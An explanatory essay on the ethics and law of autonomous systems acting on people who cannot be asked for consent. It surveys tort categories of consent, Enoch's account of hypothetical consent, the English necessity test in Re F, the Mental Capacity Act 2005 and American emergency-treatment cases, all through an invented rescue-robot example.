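# How autonomous systems should act when the people affected cannot be consulted

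## What does it mean to act on people who cannot be asked?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that selects its own actions within a task, without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, search-and-rescue robots and software agents (programs that carry out computer tasks, such as sorting files or sending messages). Many of their actions affect other people. A car may pass close to a cyclist, a robot may lift rubble off a casualty, and an agent may delete a document that a colleague still needs. An *affected party* is anyone whose body, property or interests such an action affects, whether or not they use or own the system.

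People usually find out whether they may do something to another person by asking, but sometimes nobody can answer. Doctors, police officers and passers-by faced this problem long before autonomous systems existed, and lawyers and philosophers have developed a vocabulary for it, most of which concerns consent.

### What consent does

People hold rights over their bodies, homes and belongings, and everyone else has a duty not to interfere with them. Consent lifts that duty. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, likened this power to magic because a mere nod can remove a barrier to what others may do. She wrote that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift, in lines quoted by Simons in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*. Tort law, which lets people sue each other for wrongs, has a similar Latin maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning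 that no wrong is done to a willing person. If two people agree to arm-wrestle and one hurts the other's arm during the match, the injured person has no claim for battery (unlawful touching).

A person's consent is usually given this much weight because of autonomy, meaning roughly control over one's own life. Healey (2022) sets out this reasoning in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*. If a person's rights only shut others out, she would be safe but isolated, unable to see a dentist, hug a friend or play football. She therefore also needs the power to let people in when she chooses. That power gives her control over both what others do to her and whether they wrong her by doing it.

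Healey thinks control is only part of why consent is valuable. He imagines a wife who can raise a physical barrier at will whenever her husband tries to touch her. She has complete control over whether he touches her, yet something is badly wrong with a marriage in which he pays no attention to whether she consents. Healey concludes that consent is also valuable as a shared understanding between two people, though he makes this claim mainly about close relationships.

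Control is the more relevant half when a robot rescues a casualty. A rescuer who correctly guesses what an unconscious man wants may bring about the result the man would have chosen, but the man has not controlled anything. Philosophers dispute whether a correct guess can still justify the action.

### Five kinds of consent

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, applied the categories of tort law to robotics. They criticized research on human-robot interaction for measuring preferences and leaving out consent. Studies had found, for example, that people prefer a robot to approach from the front. A robot that shoves someone from behind, out of the path of a car, goes against that preference, but the person would presumably be glad it did. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiments. It draws heavily on Simons's work, so the soundness of its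 categories depends on that legal scholarship.

*Express consent* is willingness that a person states in speech or writing. A diner tells the waiter, "You may take my plate."

*Inferred consent* is willingness that a person shows through conduct. A patient who comes in for an annual physical is willing to be touched in the ways an exam ordinarily involves, though she never says so. Lawyers group express and inferred consent together as *actual consent* because the person is willing in both cases.

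*Apparent consent* exists when a person is unwilling but the actor reasonably believes otherwise. Simons adapts an example from an American case of 1891. A ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then stands in the line and holds out her arm, and the nurse vaccinates her. The nurse is not liable. In Simons's view, the vaccination still wronged the passenger, but the law protects the nurse because anyone in her position would have read the outstretched arm the same way.

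*Presumed consent* applies when the actor knows the person has not consented but reasonably believes they would consent if asked. For example, a camper lays a sleeping bag over an acquaintance who has fallen asleep by the fire and started to shiver.

*Constructive consent* is the strangest of the five, since the law treats a person as consenting even when they openly object. For example, a man boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody may touch him. Another passenger who brushes against him while moving to the back, as the driver has asked, is not liable to him.

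Constructive consent probably does not deserve its name. In his 2017 draft Simons kept the category but limited it to cases where a reasonable person would have agreed, the intrusion is trivial, and the social benefit of going ahead without asking substantially outweighs it. Two years later a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, an influential summary of American law for which Simons was the lead drafter, advised courts to drop the category and name the real ground for their decision, such as self-defence or necessity. By 2026 Simons wanted to abandon the category altogether, according to the abstract that LexBlog (2026) published. This seems right. The man on the bus has not consented to the contact. It is justified because buses have to carry people, and the word "consent" hides that argument. A designer who wants a robot to override someone's refusal should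 likewise state the reason and defend it on its merits.

Presumed consent matters most when nobody can answer, but it is easily applied too broadly. Sarathy and colleagues define it by the actor's belief about what the person would say, and add that the law also requires a justification for the contact. Simons explains that if a reliable prediction were enough, a doctor could treat every patient according to what typical patients want, without asking even those who are awake. Simons calls actual consent the "gold standard" and says an actor who can feasibly get it must try. Without that requirement, an autonomous system with a good statistical model of human preferences would never have to ask anyone.

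*Hypothetical consent*, a related but distinct term, is the philosophers' general name for the consent a person would give under stated conditions, such as being awake, informed or rational. Simons uses the two terms interchangeably, but they can differ. A frightened man might answer differently if asked now than if he were calm and fully informed.

### Three obstacles to asking

"Could not be asked" covers at least three situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

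The person may be incapable of consenting. Unconsciousness is the clearest case, but people who can speak may also lack capacity. As Sarathy and colleagues note, the law gauges capacity by age and mental competence, so a yes from a child or from someone very drunk may not count as consent. In one of Simons's examples, police go to a woman's door after a tip that her husband is threatening her with a gun. She can talk but is too drunk to follow their explanation or decide what to do, and they carry her to the police car. Other routes to a decision are often available when someone lacks capacity. The person may recover in time, may have left instructions, or may have a representative. The American Law Institute recognises a representative's agreement as "substitute" consent if the representative has legal authority to give it.

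There may be no time to ask. Simons describes a man who stops in the middle of a road to read a message from a possible employer. Someone tackles him out of the way of an oncoming car and breaks his arm. The man was awake, sober and able to decide, and a minute's conversation would have settled the matter. In such cases it helps to ask earlier or to gain a little more time. Designers have some influence over this, because a machine that arrives fast or detects people late leaves less time to ask.

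The affected people may also be too many to consult, or unknown. Any one pedestrian along a delivery robot's route could answer a question, but nobody can ask all of them or know in advance who they will be. Waiting does not help, and no relative can answer for them all. Even if everyone could be asked, requiring each person's consent would let a single refusal halt the traffic for everyone.

Researchers who test robots in public routinely meet this third obstacle. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes a study of trash barrel robots run by hidden human operators. The university's ethics board waived parts of informed consent after finding that the risk was minimal, that the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. The researchers asked for consent afterwards from people they had recorded actively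 engaging with a robot, but not from passers-by who were only incidentally involved, because they deemed those encounters trivial. That argument is fair for trash barrel robots, but it rests entirely on how little was at stake, so it does not apply to a vehicle that could kill the people it passes.

The obstacles can also pile up. A casualty may be unconscious, unidentified and running out of time at once.

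### Whose permission counts

Someone has nearly always agreed to what an autonomous system does, such as the owner who bought it, the operator who switched it on, or the passenger who got in. But that person's agreement does not cover the whole activity.

In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo describes a man rushing to the airport who asks to borrow a car, and the owner says yes. This releases the man from his duty to the owner not to take the car, but the owner can waive only the owner's own right. Taking the car may still be wrong, perhaps because the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will be stranded for days.

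The same limit applies to machines. A passenger in a self-driving taxi may accept the risks of the ride for herself, but she cannot accept them for the cyclist in the next lane. When an employee tells a software agent to tidy a shared folder, the colleagues whose files are in it have not agreed. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which may record video of household members and visitors who never agreed to it. They suggest that designers think of "interactants" instead of users, but leave open whether such a robot may rely on apparent or presumed consent.

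Even the owner may agree without understanding what she is agreeing to. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that people may have trouble making informed decisions about social robots because they do not understand them or start with poorly founded expectations. Such an owner is a poor judge of the risks to herself, let alone to her visitors.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

A *default action* is what a system does when it has no instruction or consent from the people affected. Every system has one, whether or not its designers thought about it. A car keeps going or pulls over, and an agent proceeds or leaves the task unfinished. Doing nothing is also a default action, and it has consequences for the people affected, such as someone trapped under rubble.

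When a person cannot be asked whether he wants to be moved, leaving him where he is also happens without his consent. The law of consent can obscure this because its categories come from torts that deal mainly with things one person does to another, such as touching, threatening and confining. A rescuer can use those categories to decide whether she may lift someone, but not whether she may leave him where he is. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a robot should postpone an action when the person who ought to consent is unavailable, and elsewhere they insist that a robot must not become a mere bystander in a critical situation. They offer no rule for choosing between waiting and acting, and whether harm from inaction weighs less than harm from action is disputed.

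### An invented case: the trapped woman

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a rescue robot reaches an unconscious woman pinned in a collapsed building. If the robot frees her now, she has a 95% chance of living but loses a leg. If it waits an hour for a surgeon, she keeps the leg but her chance of living falls to 70%. Nobody at the site knows who she is.

Among 100 women in her position, immediate rescue would leave 95 alive, each without a leg. Waiting would leave 25 fewer alive, but the 70 survivors would keep both legs. If death counts as zero and life with both legs as one, freeing her now has the better expected result when life with one leg is worth more than about 0.74 (0.70 divided by 0.95). Someone else has to judge what life with one leg is worth, because the woman cannot tell them.

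She has not consented, and nothing about her could be taken as consent. Of the five candidates, only presumed consent remains, but her case differs from the shivering camper's because sensible people could disagree about the leg, whereas hardly anyone would object to a sleeping bag. She might also agree to each option if somebody could ask her about it separately.

If the woman would have agreed to the robot's action but never did, does that justify it? Should the robot go by what most people choose, what would be good for her, or what she would want, and how could it find out what she would want? Does the law allow it to do more than a human rescuer could? Forty minutes into the wait, she might open her eyes and mumble something, or a neighbour might say that she once swore never to live as an amputee. How much should either event affect the robot's decision? The two percentages are estimates,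 and one of them could be badly wrong. If the robot waits, it does not injure her itself, which may or may not make waiting the safer default. There may also be eleven other people under the same building who might need the robot's help during that hour.

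## Can consent that was never given justify an action?

A patient arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a transfusion, but most people think they may go ahead here because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts from this case because that explanation comes naturally but is hard to defend. The patient has not agreed to anything, and it is unclear why her answer in an imaginary situation should affect what doctors may do to her actual body.

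Her case is simpler than that of the woman pinned in the collapsed building, since hardly anyone would argue about whether to save her. In *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, Simons (2026) counts hypothetical or presumed consent as enough on its own to defeat a tort claim, though he adds that courts and scholars have rarely recognised it outside emergencies. The moral question is whether such consent should be enough on its own to justify an action.

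### A power that nobody used

Consent is a power that normally changes nothing until its holder uses it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in 1975 against John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an idealized situation. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. He accepted that if he would have agreed to a rule, his reasons for agreeing might make it fair to enforce the rule against him, but the hypothetical agreement itself adds nothing to those reasons.

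One objection is that hypothetical consent is not binding. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it. She gives the example of a man who weeds her garden. If she promised him $25, he has a right to the money. If he weeds the garden unasked and then demands $25, he has no right to it, even if he is correct that she would have accepted the offer. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

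The weeding example weakens the case for the doctor less than it seems to, because the gardener wants Stark to owe him and could have asked her first, while the doctor wants nothing from the patient and cannot ask. But these differences show only that the doctor behaves better than the gardener, not how the patient's hypothetical consent could help justify the transfusion.

Stark herself defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. She argues that if someone would have agreed to a moral principle, that can give her a reason to follow it voluntarily, but only her actual consent entitles others to force her. Stark discusses moral and political principles, not rescue, but her distinction would mean that the trapped woman might have good reason to accept the loss of her leg while the robot still lacked permission to cause it. Enoch wants to show that hypothetical consent can change what other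 people may do, which is harder.

### The Transitivity Argument

Suppose the doctor asks why the patient would have agreed. Presumably she wants to live, fears death, and cares about people and projects she can return to only if she survives. These already look like sufficient reasons to give her blood, so the prediction that she would agree seems redundant. Judith Jarvis Thomson and several other philosophers have made versions of this objection. Enoch set it out step by step and named it the Transitivity Argument. It applies to the transfusion as follows.

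1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. "Because of" is transitive: if A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

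Premise 1 is what the defender of hypothetical consent believes. The critic grants it in order to show that it undermines itself.

A defender who denies premise 2 would have to say that the patient would consent for no reason at all. Enoch finds this implausible. One could ask what she would say in countless imaginary situations, and people choose the one in which she is awake because there she can respond to the things that matter to her. If she would consent there for no reason, it would be odd to care about her answer.

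Premise 3 is vulnerable when "because" shifts from giving a cause to giving a justification. If a patient would agree to a transfusion only because she thinks the doctor is an angel, her delusion would cause her to agree, but it is not a reason to give the transfusion. It therefore cannot replace her consent as the justification. Enoch notes this gap but does not rely on it, because people often have good reasons for what they would agree to.

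He accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5, using an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to know why a substance affected an organism, "it was soluble" may be a better explanation than a description of its structure, since a substance with a different structure would have had the same effect as long as it dissolved. Solubility therefore explains something even though it depends on physics.

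Someone who has the owner's actual consent to borrow a ladder does not need to know why the owner gave it. Hypothetical consent may work in the same way. The patient might agree to a transfusion out of love of life, blind obedience to doctors, duty to her family, or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all of these cases, and impermissible when she would refuse, then its permissibility depends on whether she would agree, whatever her reason.

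This reply defeats the Transitivity Argument as a general proof, but, as Enoch acknowledges, it shows only that hypothetical consent *could* justify an action. He still has to explain why it would matter, and Dworkin's objection remains unanswered.

### Sovereignty and nonalienation

Enoch proposes asking what actual consent is for, then checking whether hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water fails this test because it cannot quench thirst, which is what people want water for. Consent serves more than one purpose, so the answer can differ from case to case. Enoch distinguishes two concerns that are both called autonomy.

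*Sovereignty* is having the final say over what is yours to decide. Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. If she still refuses when he insists, she fails to respect his autonomy, because the salt in his dinner is his decision. This is true even though she may be right about his health and a bland dinner does not threaten any of his deep commitments.

*Nonalienation* is being able to live by one's own deep commitments. A person loses it when others treat her in ways that go against those commitments, so that her life stops being her own.

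Hypothetical consent cannot serve sovereignty. If a decision belongs to someone, only the decision she actually makes counts, not the one she would have made in other circumstances. Dworkin is right about these cases. But hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because a doctor can treat an unconscious woman in line with her commitments even though she has exercised no power over the decision.

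The distinction also explains why hypothetical consent seems worthless in some settings. Enoch holds that once a woman has refused sex, no claim about what she would have said could make it permissible, because what matters most there is that the decision is hers. Similarly, a dictator whose policies matched his subjects' deepest values would still be a dictator. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate, which concedes a good deal to Dworkin.

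Sarathy and colleagues worry that presumed consent erodes personal autonomy, and ask whether robots should rely on it only for a few specially designed behaviours. On Enoch's account, the danger is greatest when the person is able to decide, because a robot that acts on its prediction of her choice takes the decision away from her. The robot takes less away from an unconscious person, because she is not deciding anything at that moment.

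### The religious patient and the anxious patient

To show that nonalienation matters, Enoch imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion, he supposes, commits her to refusing the transfusion. Survival would be equally good for both patients, and neither has said anything. If only their good and their actual consent mattered, the doctor would have equal reason to treat both. Yet the doctor seems to have more reason to hesitate over the Christian Scientist. Enoch is unsure whether the doctor must let her die, and claims only that her commitment makes some moral difference.

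A third patient would also refuse if he were awake, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him once he is unconscious. Since the Christian Scientist would refuse too, predicting that a patient would refuse does not settle whether the doctor may treat him.

Asking what the two patients would want if they were rational does not distinguish them either, because we can suppose that both the fear and the faith are irrational. Asking how they would feel afterwards does not help. Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were glad she had survived.

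Enoch explains the difference by the place each attitude has in the person's life, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires. The anxious man wants to avoid the needle but may also wish he didn't have this fear, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and wants to remain someone who refuses it. Enoch calls overriding her refusal an assault on her self.

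This is persuasive but demanding, because a rescuer must know why a stranger would refuse as well as whether she would. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* describes the philosopher Brudney's attempt to break the question down. He considers how stable a patient's values have been, how well they fit together, how far the patient has affirmed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them. His examples are a devout, lifelong Jehovah's Witness and a recent, lukewarm convert who has belonged to several faiths. Under the usual standard neither man receives blood, because neither would want it, but Brudney objects to treating them alike.

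His measures fit Enoch's account but also show how it could go wrong in practice. A recent convert may hold his faith more deeply than someone born into it, and a doctor in a hurry can't easily tell. Enoch sets aside the problems of building his view into institutions, and says that people may not want the state diagnosing which parts of a citizen's character are central. The same caution applies to a machine that uses data about someone to infer how deeply they hold a conviction.

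### Do commitments make consent redundant again?

Enoch himself raises the objection that hypothetical consent may be redundant if the Christian Scientist's deep commitments already explain why her refusal matters. He answers that a Jehovah's Witness with quite different beliefs would give the doctor the same reason to hold back. The doctor is responding to the fact that the patient would refuse because of a deep commitment, not to religious doctrine, which he may well think false.

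Enoch then describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as sincere as the others but would give in and ask for blood if he were awake and facing death. His commitments count against the transfusion, even though he would consent to it. Enoch finds it unclear what the doctor should do. The case feels different to him from both that of a steadfast believer and that of a patient with no religious objection, which suggests that commitments and hypothetical consent both matter.

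The first answer shows that the commitments matter because they are the patient's own, but not that the patient's hypothetical consent or refusal matters in addition. The case of the weak-willed patient is better evidence, but it rests on an intuition that even Enoch is hesitant about. He says he is tempted not to care which explanation is right, since a supporter of hypothetical consent gets most of what she wants either way. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a rescuer has to know whether to predict what a terrified person trapped under rubble would say or to work out what she has valued for most of her life.

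An unpublished paper by Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch cites, raises another difficulty. Suppose an absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Taking it seems wrong even though he would consent if asked. Enoch also considers the reverse case, a patient who deeply wants to survive but believes her religion forbids her to *consent* to a transfusion, though not to receive one. She would never say yes, and she might be relieved if nobody asked.

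Both cases refute the simple rule that an action is permissible whenever the person would say yes to it. They are weaker objections to Enoch's view, because he can say that the colleague cares about being the one who decides what happens to his books. Enoch also suggests asking what an ideally placed adviser to this person would recommend that others do, given that the person has not actually agreed. The adviser could tell you to leave the book alone. Some people care about being asked, so even if a rescue robot correctly predicts their answer, the prediction does not fully replace asking them.

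### The unsafe bridge

In a case that Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. You do not share a language, and an interpreter would arrive too late, so you hold him back. Unlike the unconscious patient, he objects. Enoch suggests that the restraint may still be permissible because the man would have agreed to it, or changed his plans, if he had known the bridge was unstable.

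This seems to conflict with what Enoch says about sovereignty, because the man has decided to cross, and a decision he would have made with better information should not count against the one he made. The best answer is probably that he has decided to cross a bridge he believes is sound and has decided nothing about a collapsing one. Holding him until the interpreter arrives lets him make that decision himself.

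*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) reaches a similar result for a pedestrian without using hypothetical consent. On its definition, you violate someone's autonomy if, without her informed consent, you act on a plan that you must rationally see as inconsistent with her own ethical plan. Suppose a pedestrian starts across the street to catch a bus and does not notice a car, and someone pulls her back. The rescuer uses force but does not violate her autonomy, because the rescuer can rationally believe that the two plans apply under contradictory conditions, since her plan to catch the bus did not include being hit by a car.

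This approach is attractive because it relies on a plan the person actually has. But it covers only mistakes about the facts. If the man on the riverbank knows that the bridge may collapse and wants to cross anyway, he has made the relevant decision, and whoever holds him back is overriding it. The approach also gives little guidance about the trapped woman, who has no plan about whether to risk her life to save her leg.

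### Is consent only evidence of what is good for someone?

On a simpler view, the doctor should do what is good for the patient, and the patient's hypothetical consent is only evidence of what that is. Enoch compares this to some Christians asking "What would Jesus do?" They can treat his imagined choice as evidence that an act is right without thinking it is right *because* Jesus would do it. Enoch allows that this view may fully explain minor cases, such as touching a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop.

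Enoch denies that this is a complete explanation when more is at stake, and his main counterexample is the Christian Scientist. Thomson suggests in reply that if the doctor should withhold the blood, that is because surviving by a means the patient abhors would be *bad* for her. Enoch responds that we can suppose survival would be good for this patient, all things considered, and that she would even admit it. Her religion may forbid transfusions in the way that morality forbids murder, without any promise that obedience will leave her better off.

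A defender of Thomson could say that living by one's own convictions is part of what makes a life good. In a 2020 article, Enoch writes that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal. This brings the two views closer, but they still differ because a person can put a commitment above her own good, as parents do when they give up a career for a child. Enoch's position therefore seems stronger than the view that consent is only evidence. But someone who, unlike Enoch, sees no difference between the Christian Scientist and the ordinary patient has little reason to accept it.

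The two views can recommend different actions in the case of the trapped woman. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she has always thought life without a leg would be worth only 0.6 of life with both, but that she would adapt after the amputation and live a life worth 0.85. By her present values, immediate rescue, with its 95% chance of survival, scores 0.57 (0.95 × 0.6). Waiting for the surgeon, with its 70% chance, scores 0.70 because she would keep the leg, so she would choose to wait. Measured by how her life would actually go, immediate rescue scores about 0.81 (0.95 × 0.85), while waiting still scores 0.70. A robot acting only for her good would free her immediately, while one following her hypothetical consent would wait, unless it assumes that she knows how well she would adapt.

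### What may a rescuer imagine changing?

That last assumption matters because every claim about hypothetical consent imagines the person under changed conditions, and a rescuer can often determine the answer by choosing those conditions.

The least questionable change is to imagine the person awake and able to decide, but otherwise unchanged. Even this is imprecise, because the woman awake under a beam, in pain and afraid, might answer differently than she would have at her kitchen table a week earlier. The same problem arises with the weak-willed Christian Scientist.

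Imagining how the person would respond if she were informed is also fairly safe, because it corrects her beliefs without changing her values. We imagine that the man at the bridge learns about the bridge and then reacts in his own way. Still, the rescuer should add only facts that he has good grounds to believe. "She would agree if she understood how good life as an amputee can be" already starts to mix information with a value judgment.

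Fear is a harder case. A rescuer may want to know what someone would say if she were calm, and Enoch's account supports asking this when she would disown the fear herself. If an anxious patient wishes that his dread of needles had no influence over him, the doctor can disregard it without imposing anything on him. The test is whether the patient, not the doctor, regards the attitude as foreign to him.

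Of the conditions added to hypothetical consent, the dangerous one is that the person be rational. This does little harm if it means only that she picks effective means to her own ends. But philosophers often mean that she responds correctly to the reasons there are. A rescuer who asks what she would choose in that sense is asking what there is most reason to do, and he will answer with his own view. A doctor who believes that no rational person refuses a life-saving transfusion can conclude that every Christian Scientist would consent if she were rational, so no refusal could stop him. Enoch points out that the Transitivity Argument also regains its force, because what a person would consent to now depends on the reasons for consenting.

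David Estlund goes further in his theory of political authority. He holds that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, a refusal has no effect, and the person is under the authority as if she had agreed. One objection is that many people never had the chance to consent or refuse. *Normative consent and authority* replies by considering whether it would have been wrong for them to refuse if they had been given the chance. Enoch thinks this theory is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument. It would also be a bad model for a rescuer, because whatever makes it wrong to refuse would already justify the rescue, and the rescuer would do better to state that justification openly.

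This risk arises in psychiatric practice. *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*, an interview study of Swedish psychiatrists, reports that some defended compulsory treatment as something the patient would "hypothetically or ideally" consent to. Research cited in the paper gives them some support, since most psychiatric inpatients who regained capacity approved of the decisions others had made for them. But the psychiatrists often presumed that patients who needed compulsory treatment could not decide for themselves, and they did not treat lack of capacity as an important condition for imposing it. The paper suggests that they were mostly concerned with doing good and preventing harm. When they said a patient would "ideally" consent, they were relying on their own judgment about what was good for the patient. The patient's later approval does not fully remove this worry, because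 the treatment may itself have changed the patient's outlook.

Ordinary people do not seem to require actual consent to be rational either. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk abstract from the University of Oxford, reports studies in which people counted consent as valid if the patient had the capacity to decide autonomously, even when she did not make the decision rationally or authentically. Popular opinion cannot settle a moral question, but it would be strange to let a patient decide unreasonably while she is awake and then hold her to a higher standard when she is unconscious.

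### What this means for the trapped woman

The robot may imagine the woman awake and aware of both survival rates, but it must not assume that she would weigh survival against the loss of a limb as its designers would. If it knew that she was a dancer who had built her life around her work, nonalienation would give it a reason to wait for the surgeon. That reason would be much weaker if she only had a horror of amputation that she herself considered silly.

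The robot can act on her hypothetical consent only to the extent that it has evidence about her in particular, and at the moment it has none. It could fall back on what most people in her position would choose, but that is weak evidence of her own commitments. How well anyone can predict those commitments is a separate problem.

Hypothetical consent could also permit two actions without settling which one the robot should take, because the person affected might agree to each if it were offered alone. The robot would then have to work out which she would choose if offered both. If it can't, it has to decide based on what would be good for her.

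## What do law and emergency medicine require of a rescuer who cannot ask?

Courts and legislatures decide when someone may act for a person who cannot consent. Their rules are more specific than philosophical accounts of hypothetical consent, because a judge has to settle how hard the rescuer should have tried to reach someone, how much he was allowed to do, and who pays if he made a mistake.

### The English necessity test

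The leading statement of English common law (judge-made law) on this question is the House of Lords' decision in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), usually called *Re F*. F was a 36-year-old hospital patient with the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient, every ordinary method of contraception had serious drawbacks for her, and a pregnancy would have been disastrous. Nobody involved disputed that sterilisation was in her best interests. But F could not consent to the operation, and no court had the power to consent on an adult's behalf.

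Lord Goff, one of the five judges, was startled to find that no English case settled whether doctors could lawfully treat someone in her position. He based his answer on necessity. Older cases allowed people to pull down a house to stop the Great Fire of London, or to enter a neighbour's land to keep a fire from spreading to their own. Lord Goff also pointed to cases in which someone helps another person without their consent, for example by dragging a man out of the path of a vehicle.

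A rescuer can rely on this principle only if it is impracticable to communicate with the person who needs help, and if a reasonable person would, in all the circumstances, take the same action in the best interests of the person being helped. Lord Goff added that a rescuer may not step in if someone more appropriate is available and willing to act, or go against the person's known wishes, as far as the person was capable of forming them rationally. He also said that if a patient is only temporarily unconscious, a surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes up and can decide the rest.

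Lord Goff said that the principle is "one of necessity, not of emergency". An emergency often leaves no time to ask, but asking can be impracticable for other reasons. Ships' masters in distant ports, for example, once had to act for owners they could not reach for a long time. F would never be able to decide, so her doctors had nothing to gain by waiting. For people like her, necessity also covers routine care such as dentistry, help with dressing and being put to bed.

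Lord Goff's principle covers only help given to the person whose body or property the rescuer interferes with. It therefore does not cover a delivery robot that cannot consult the pedestrians along its route, because the robot is not helping them. Whether necessity can excuse harming one person to save others is a separate question, which self-driving vehicles raise. For minor contact, Lord Goff relied on a general exception for touching that people accept in everyday life, such as jostling in a crowded street. He considered it artificial to say that people in a crowd have impliedly consented, which supports dropping the idea of constructive consent. A robot that brushes against someone on the pavement might come under this exception, but only if people generally accept such contact from robots, and it is not yet clear whether they do.

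In an example of Lord Goff's that is close to the case of the trapped woman, a surgeon amputates an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from the wreckage after a railway accident. Necessity may make this lawful. The woman's case is difficult because she could keep her limb by waiting and accepting a greater risk of death, an option Lord Goff did not suppose the passenger had.

The judges also left doctors a good deal of room to disagree. They applied the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 negligence case, under which a doctor must act in line with a responsible and competent body of professional opinion. Lord Bridge wanted the same standard for claims of unlawful touching and negligence, because otherwise a doctor might face one claim for treating an unconscious patient and another for failing to treat her. Under this test, if some competent doctors would free the woman immediately and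 others would wait for the surgeon, either decision could be lawful, and the test does not determine which is better.

The judges were more cautious about sterilisation because it is usually irreversible and takes away a fundamental right. Lord Brandon thought doctors should, as a matter of good practice, first ask a court to declare the operation lawful, partly because carers might otherwise act wrongly or for improper motives. Lord Griffiths would have made it unlawful to operate without the court's approval. Someone trapped under a beam cannot wait for a court hearing, but the designers of rescue robots have months to seek an outside opinion.

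### Best interests under the Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now governs most such decisions about adults in England and Wales. It keeps the best-interests standard and sets out how to reach the decision, but it does not define "best interests" because, according to its official notes, the term has to cover so many situations.

Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a decision-maker must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Before treating the person as unable to decide, the decision-maker must take all practicable steps to help them do so, and an unwise choice does not by itself show that they lack capacity. If the person lacks capacity, section 4 prohibits the decision-maker from judging their best interests merely from their age, appearance, or a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions, and requires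 the decision-maker to consider whether they are likely to regain capacity, and when.

The decision-maker should also take into account the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, according to Cheshire East Council's guide for residents, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. This is broader than Lord Brandon's definition in *Re F*, which equated best interests with saving the patient's life or protecting her physical or mental health. The people whose views count under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* include her carers, anyone she has named for the purpose, and anyone who holds a power of attorney for her. A decision-maker who has taken these steps complies with the best-interests section if he reasonably believes that his decision is in her best interests, but good intentions do not protect him if he skipped the steps.

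An advance refusal has more force than other past wishes. An adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, and if the refusal is valid and applies to the situation, doctors must follow it even if they think treating the patient would be better for her. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. A doctor who gives a refused treatment is liable only if he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed.

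A neighbour's report that the trapped woman once swore never to live as an amputee would not be a binding refusal of a life-saving amputation. It would still be evidence of her wishes, and the Act would require the rescuer to consider it.

### The American emergency rule

Section 892D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, allows a rescuer to act without consent on two conditions. An emergency must make it necessary, or apparently necessary, to act before the rescuer can obtain consent from the person or from someone entitled to give it for her. The rescuer must also have no reason to believe that she would refuse.

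That last condition is easier to meet than the test for presumed consent, which requires a reasonable belief that the person would agree. A rescuer who knows nothing about a stranger may have no grounds to believe she would agree or refuse, and Section 892D still lets him act. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* traces the rule to the premise that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care because incapacity kept her from consenting. This premise is convincing for a transfusion but less so for the loss of the trapped woman's leg.

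Courts have strictly limited emergency treatment without consent when patients can still speak for themselves. In *Shine v. Vega*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered the case of Catherine Shine, a lifelong asthmatic (Marshall, 1999). During a severe attack in 1990, a hospital doctor had a breathing tube forced into her airway despite her repeated and vigorous objections. Her father later sued the doctor and the hospital. A jury found for the defendants, but the court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. According to ElderLawAnswers' *Shine v. Vega* (1999), the court held that the emergency exception applies only when the patient is incapable of consenting and would suffer imminent harm without treatment, and that it cannot override a refusal by a patient who is capable of consenting.

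The result was different in *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993). Doctors restrained and sedated a very drunk patient who objected to a procedure, and he later sued for battery. LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* reports that the Rhode Island Supreme Court accepted the emergency exception as a defence, and adds that drunk patients often fight attempts to examine them. Shine and Miller both resisted, but their cases differ in whether the patient had the capacity to refuse. A robot that judged by resistance alone would abandon some people who cannot understand their danger if it took every struggle as a refusal, and would repeat what happened to Shine if it took struggling as a sign of confusion.

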